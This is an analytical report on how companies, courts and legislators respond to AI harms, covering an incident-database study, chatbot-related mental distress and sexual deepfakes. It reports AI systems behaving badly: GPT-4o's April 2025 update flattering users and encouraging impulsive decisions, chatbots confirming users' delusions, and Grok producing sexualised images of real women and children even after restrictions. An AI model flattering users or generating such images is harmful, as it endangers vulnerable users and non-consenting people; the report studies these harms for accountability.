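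Only 5 of the 163 reports were official responses that the organisation had offered unprompted. Most of the others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame someone else, or described the reactions of victims and politicians. In the five official responses, the organisations promised improvement but explained almost nothing about what they had learned or would do differently. For instance, after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, Microsoft published a blog post that described releasing Tay to a mass audience on Twitter as the logical next step.

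It might seem that victims would do better when they know whom to blame. Richards and colleagues found no sign of this:

| Who built and who used the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

With only 48 incidents in the right-hand column, the difference in the first row could easily be chance. If responses were unrelated to who was responsible, about 22 of the 48 would fall in that row, give or take three or four, and there are about 16. The difference in the second row is too large to be chance, with about 14 incidents where four or five would be expected. But when nobody knows who made or used a system, there is no company to respond. The tagged reports in that row show other people demanding action, so they are evidence of public pressure, not accountability.

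Four-fifths of the incidents in which both parties were unknown involved deepfakes. In the best-documented case, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student founded a charity and lobbied in Washington, and state and federal politicians promised or reintroduced bills. Richards and colleagues think the lack of a legal remedy drove people to demand a new law. That is plausible, but the case also had identifiable victims, a close community and an obvious wrong, which most diffuse harms lack.

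A company's response may also depend on who is harmed. When a Microsoft system harmed another organisation, the company opened a formal investigation within a month, whereas its response to Tay's users was the blog post. Richards and colleagues call their evidence for this tentative, and comparing two incidents can't support a much stronger conclusion. When users did get a substantial response from a large technology company, it was usually because a regulator could apply an existing law on trade or data.

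The study can't show how often organisations respond to AI harm in general, because a database built on news reports would miss faults that companies fix quietly and complaints they answer in private. The database's editors also applied their own definition of a response loosely.

Richards and colleagues were most troubled by incidents in which a government agency's use of AI harmed the public, because some involved wrongful arrests, yet there was hardly any debate. The only tagged response they found to such incidents came after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, when the Detroit police announced new safeguards for facial recognition while defending its use.

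## Two recent cases: chatbot-related mental distress and sexual deepfakes

Chatbot-related mental distress and sexual deepfakes both began as scattered, private harms to individuals and have since led to lawsuits, new laws and product changes. In each case, some responses took days and others took years.

### A warning before any cases

In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist whose group later searched hospital records for harm from chatbots, published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases. Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that Østergaard imagined examples instead, such as a person convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on them through the chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard describes the idea as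 a gut feeling he had after trying ChatGPT.

The first prominent lawsuit concerned a suicide rather than delusions. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024, 14 months after the editorial.

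### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

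OpenAI's checks before launch also missed the sycophancy. The new version did well in general tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. Sharma and colleagues later found with Claude that user approval is a poor test for flattery.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly, in three days, but it kept offering GPT-4o itself, which had been available since May 2024. In later lawsuits, plaintiffs blamed the model for much more than what happened in those few days. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which the company described as less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some paying customers complained, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

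OpenAI (2026) set the model's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, nine and a half months after the April reversal, but left it available to software developers. The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions over the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

### Who connected the cases

Relatives of users were probably the first to publicly connect cases of delusion. In the spring of 2025 a teacher wrote on Reddit about a partner who had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor, and others replied with similar stories. *Rolling Stone* reported several such cases in May, and the *New York Times* followed in June with the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant who had talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. Much the same thing happened after the Chicago television programme that Felstiner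 and colleagues describe.

Østergaard had the hypothesis first, and users and relatives had been writing to him since 2023. But his second editorial, which described emerging cases and called for proper clinical reports, did not come out until August 2025, after the press coverage. Nobody knows when such delusions became common enough to matter, so this two-year gap can't be treated as the detection lag.

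Views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Dolan links the jump to news coverage and to OpenAI's sycophantic update. News coverage is the better explanation, since OpenAI had withdrawn the update by the end of April.

### Lawsuits, laws and product changes

In August 2025 OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September.

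California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October. Besides the yearly count of crisis referrals, the law requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and it lets injured users sue. The same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional dependence, and described changes to how ChatGPT responds to them.

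In November seven more lawsuits followed, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Also that month, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. On 9 December attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies about sycophantic and delusional AI answers (Friedman, 2025).

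In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The companies did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

States then began to sue. Kentucky's case against Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and that several others subpoenaed the company about user safety. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. On 14 October eight more states sued, and two days later the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new private cases, including one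 over the death of a 15-year-old.

| Date | Event | Months since Østergaard's warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | 14 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws its update | 20 |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports several cases of delusion | 21 |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, OpenAI publishes figures | 26 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle | 29 |
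| February 2026 | Østergaard's group reports 38 patients | 30 |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI together | 38 |

The first systematic count of patients came 16 months after the first lawsuit and four months after the first California law. Courts and legislators were therefore responding mainly to individual stories rather than to a measured rate of harm.

### What remains disputed about cause

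Chat histories that Moore and colleagues collected show that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions. It is much less clear how often this causes illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users, so none followed real patients. In that test, chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at.

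Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but calls his own opinion uninteresting until somebody tests it. In August 2026, he and Munkholm published some of the best evidence so far, the case of a student who became manic while using ChatGPT heavily. They report that doctors found no drug use or physical illness that could explain the mania. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot, so the heavy use could have been partly an early symptom.

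OpenAI will probably argue in court that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That could be a strong defence against an individual claim because, as in the earlier example about reporting duties, it may be impossible to tell which people the chatbot made ill.

The states have partly avoided this problem by using consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading the public about a product's safety. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta this way, and a judge later added $567 million. The cases against OpenAI may therefore depend on whether the company told the truth about ChatGPT. A state would still have to show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI claimed, but it could use evidence about many users instead of proving what caused each injury, which makes this approach well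 suited to diffuse harm.

### Deepfakes from the first victims to a federal law

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video, made without a real person's consent, that shows them naked or in a sexual act. This kind of abuse existed before deepfake technology. In 2012 Noelle Martin, an Australian student, found pictures of herself online that had been edited into pornography. She campaigned for years for a law against such images, and New South Wales passed one in 2017.

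In December 2017, the technology site Motherboard reported on AI-made videos of celebrities that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had posted. Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub banned such videos in February 2018, but the videos kept spreading. That April, attackers circulated a fake sexual video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to intimidate her. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in July 2019, 19 months after the first report. That year, the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic.

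The United States had no federal law against sexual deepfakes until the Take It Down Act of 2025. The campaign for a law gained strength in October 2023, with cases of fake nude images of students in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old student in the Texas case, waited nearly nine months for Snapchat to remove the pictures, which it did after a call from Senator Ted Cruz's office. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got more than 45 million views. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the act that June.

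President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the incidents in the two schools and more than seven years after Motherboard's report. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but gave them until 19 May 2026 to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. In April 2026, a man in Ohio pleaded guilty and became the first person convicted under the criminal part of the Act.

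Civil liberties groups warned that people could abuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material, because a platform short of time may delete material before checking it. The rule also depends on victims finding the image, since they can't ask for the removal of a fake they don't know about.

### A shift in March 2022

Abraham and colleagues, who compared driverless car incidents with California's crash reports, also studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. The incidents include fraud and political fakes as well as sexual ones. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022, then surged in 2023.

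The researchers then tried to remove the effects of exposure and publicity. They fitted a model that predicts monthly incidents from the availability of deepfake software and Google searches for the word "deepfake". They treated the part of the counts that the model did not explain as a sign of excess risk, and used an algorithm to find lasting shifts in it. The main shift came in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts. The unexplained part then stayed high for all 43 remaining months, but no month reached the threshold for an acute outbreak.

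This would not have given anyone a year's warning. The algorithm found the March 2022 shift only in 2025, using three and a half years of later data. An analyst at the time would have seen one slightly unusual month.

The measure of exposure is also weak. It counts the stars, a kind of bookmark, that people gave to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star shows interest in a project, not how many deepfakes anyone made with it, and the count leaves out people who used commercial services. If real use grew faster than the number of stars after 2022, the model's risk estimate would rise even if each use had become no more harmful. Abraham and colleagues got the same result when they changed how quickly old stars lose their weight, but that check does not help if stars are a poor measure of use.

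The lack of an acute phase may also be partly a result of how the threshold works. An acute month had to be 2 standard deviations above the average. If a series simply moves to a higher level and stays there for a share *p* of its length, and the average and standard deviation come from the whole series, the higher level is this many standard deviations above the average:

√((1 − p) / p)

Here *p* is 43/103, which gives about 1.2. Even a perfectly clean, permanent rise of this length could not reach 2, however large it was. The rise may therefore have been large even though no single month stood out sharply, and an early warning system that waited for a spike would have missed it.

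Abraham and colleagues call the period since March 2022 "endemic and unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level. The period would instead be "endemic and mitigated" under their full six-phase scheme.

They blame the lack of a *choke point*, a firm, platform or authority that can stop a harmful use because the use must pass through it. Uber suspended its self-driving tests immediately after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But nobody could recall deepfake software, because thousands of people had copied it before any regulator paid attention.

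### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, three months after that series ends, users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and some children, and Grok posted the images publicly. One company was therefore in a position to block a very large number of sexual deepfakes.

Estimates of the scale vary. AI Forensics, a research group cited by Gomez and colleagues, put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above AI Forensics' estimated peak. The two estimates count different things, and the Center did not check whether the people shown had consented. Both still imply that Grok made more than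 100,000 such images a day at its peak.

The response took a few weeks:

- *9 January*: X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying customers.
- *10 and 11 January*: Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok.
- *12 January*: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens a formal investigation into X.
- *14 January*: California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X says that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.
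- *26 January*: the European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

The Take It Down Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images was four months from taking effect. It would have worked poorly anyway, because a victim would have had to report each image while users kept making more.

Fewer sexualised images appeared publicly on X, but Grok still made them. After X announced its new limits, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The first country to block Grok restored access by early February, after X promised further safeguards.

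New laws followed. In February, Britain brought into force a law, passed the year before, that makes it an offence to create such images. The EU's AI Omnibus, the package that delayed the rules on high-risk systems, also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban applies from December 2026.

### Why some responses were faster

The two harms differ in several ways that could affect how quickly people respond:

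| | Chatbot distress | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible evidence | Long private conversations | An image that most people recognise as wrong |
| Identifiable victims | Often only after a death or a stay in hospital | The person shown, if they learn of it |
| Existing legal category | Product liability and consumer protection, rarely applied to chatbots | Laws on intimate images, which legislators could extend to fakes |
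| Choke point | The company that runs the chatbot | None for software that anyone can copy, but X for Grok |

The evidence, victims and legal category were all clearer for sexual deepfakes than for chatbot-related distress, but which harm got the faster response depends on when one starts counting. The first American state law on sexual deepfakes came into force 19 months after the first press report. California enacted SB 243 five months after *Rolling Stone* reported several cases of delusion, but 26 months after Østergaard's warning. The two harms differ in four ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

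Comparisons within each harm are more informative:

| Problem | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April 2025 update | Release | Start of withdrawal | 3 days |
| GPT-4o itself | Withdrawal of the update | Retirement from ChatGPT | 9.5 months |
| Grok images on X | Late December 2025 | Main restriction | About 3 weeks |
| Sexual deepfakes in general | First press report | US removal duty takes effect | 8 years 5 months |

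The last two rows involve the same kind of image, equally visible and with the same kind of victim. The clearest difference is that X could change Grok, while nobody could change the copied software. (By 2026 there was also much more public anger about deepfakes, and several countries already had laws against them, so the choke point does not explain all of the difference.)

OpenAI controlled both the April update and GPT-4o, so a choke point alone does not ensure a quick response. The update was a sudden change that users could compare with the week before, and the company had little to lose by reversing it. Users had no such comparison for GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, and some paying customers wanted to keep the model. Companies seem to act quickly when a harm is visible and their customers would not miss its cause, but diffuse harms often meet neither condition.

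Identifiable victims matter too, but they may need help from someone powerful. Celebrities, journalists and students had been victims of deepfakes for years before Congress acted, and Berry's pictures stayed online until a senator's office called. Lawyers gave bereaved families similar help in the chatbot case. Few people whom a chatbot has made slightly lonelier will find a senator or a lawyer to help them.

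### Did the responses reduce harm?

The best evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut ChatGPT's undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. It measured this in three ways. The first two columns compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with GPT-4o. The second column comes from pass rates that OpenAI published.

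| Subject | Fall in real conversations | Fall in automated tests | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, so ChatGPT's answers probably did get better, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians, who judged difficult conversations, found smaller gains than the headline figures, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The figures also measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to users. If the same vulnerable people received half as many bad answers, the number who became ill could fall by half, or by much less if one bad conversation is enough to make someone ill.

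OpenAI's record also suggests that public attention affected its timing. Before April 2025, the company had discussed the risks of sycophancy and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not routinely test for either before launch. Within a week of the failed update, it promised to add tests for sycophancy. In October, after months of press coverage and the Raine lawsuit, it said it would also test for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Public attention led to more than announcements, because these tests can stop a bad model before anyone uses it.

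The protections for teenagers are harder to judge. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October 2026 that some of them did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). All the harm the eight states allege may have happened before OpenAI introduced the teenage version in August, so the lawsuits provide little evidence about whether that version is safer.

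For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues looked for changes in their series after particular policies. They found a large fall after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, but either no fall or a rise after the broad government measures of 2022 to 2024, including the EU's AI Act. They conclude that rules reduce risk when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. The Grok episode supports this plausible conclusion, but the analysis behind it is weak. The database held very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so a few missing news stories could create an apparent fall. The AI Act's main duties had not taken effect by 2024, so it could hardly have reduced deepfake incidents by then.

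The Take It Down Act will produce better evidence only if platforms publish how many removal requests they receive and how quickly they respond. Even then, requests could rise because people make more deepfakes or because more victims learn of their rights, and faster removal would reduce the harm from each image without reducing the number of images. Repeatedly asking a random sample of teenagers whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them would be more informative, although it would still miss those who never found out.
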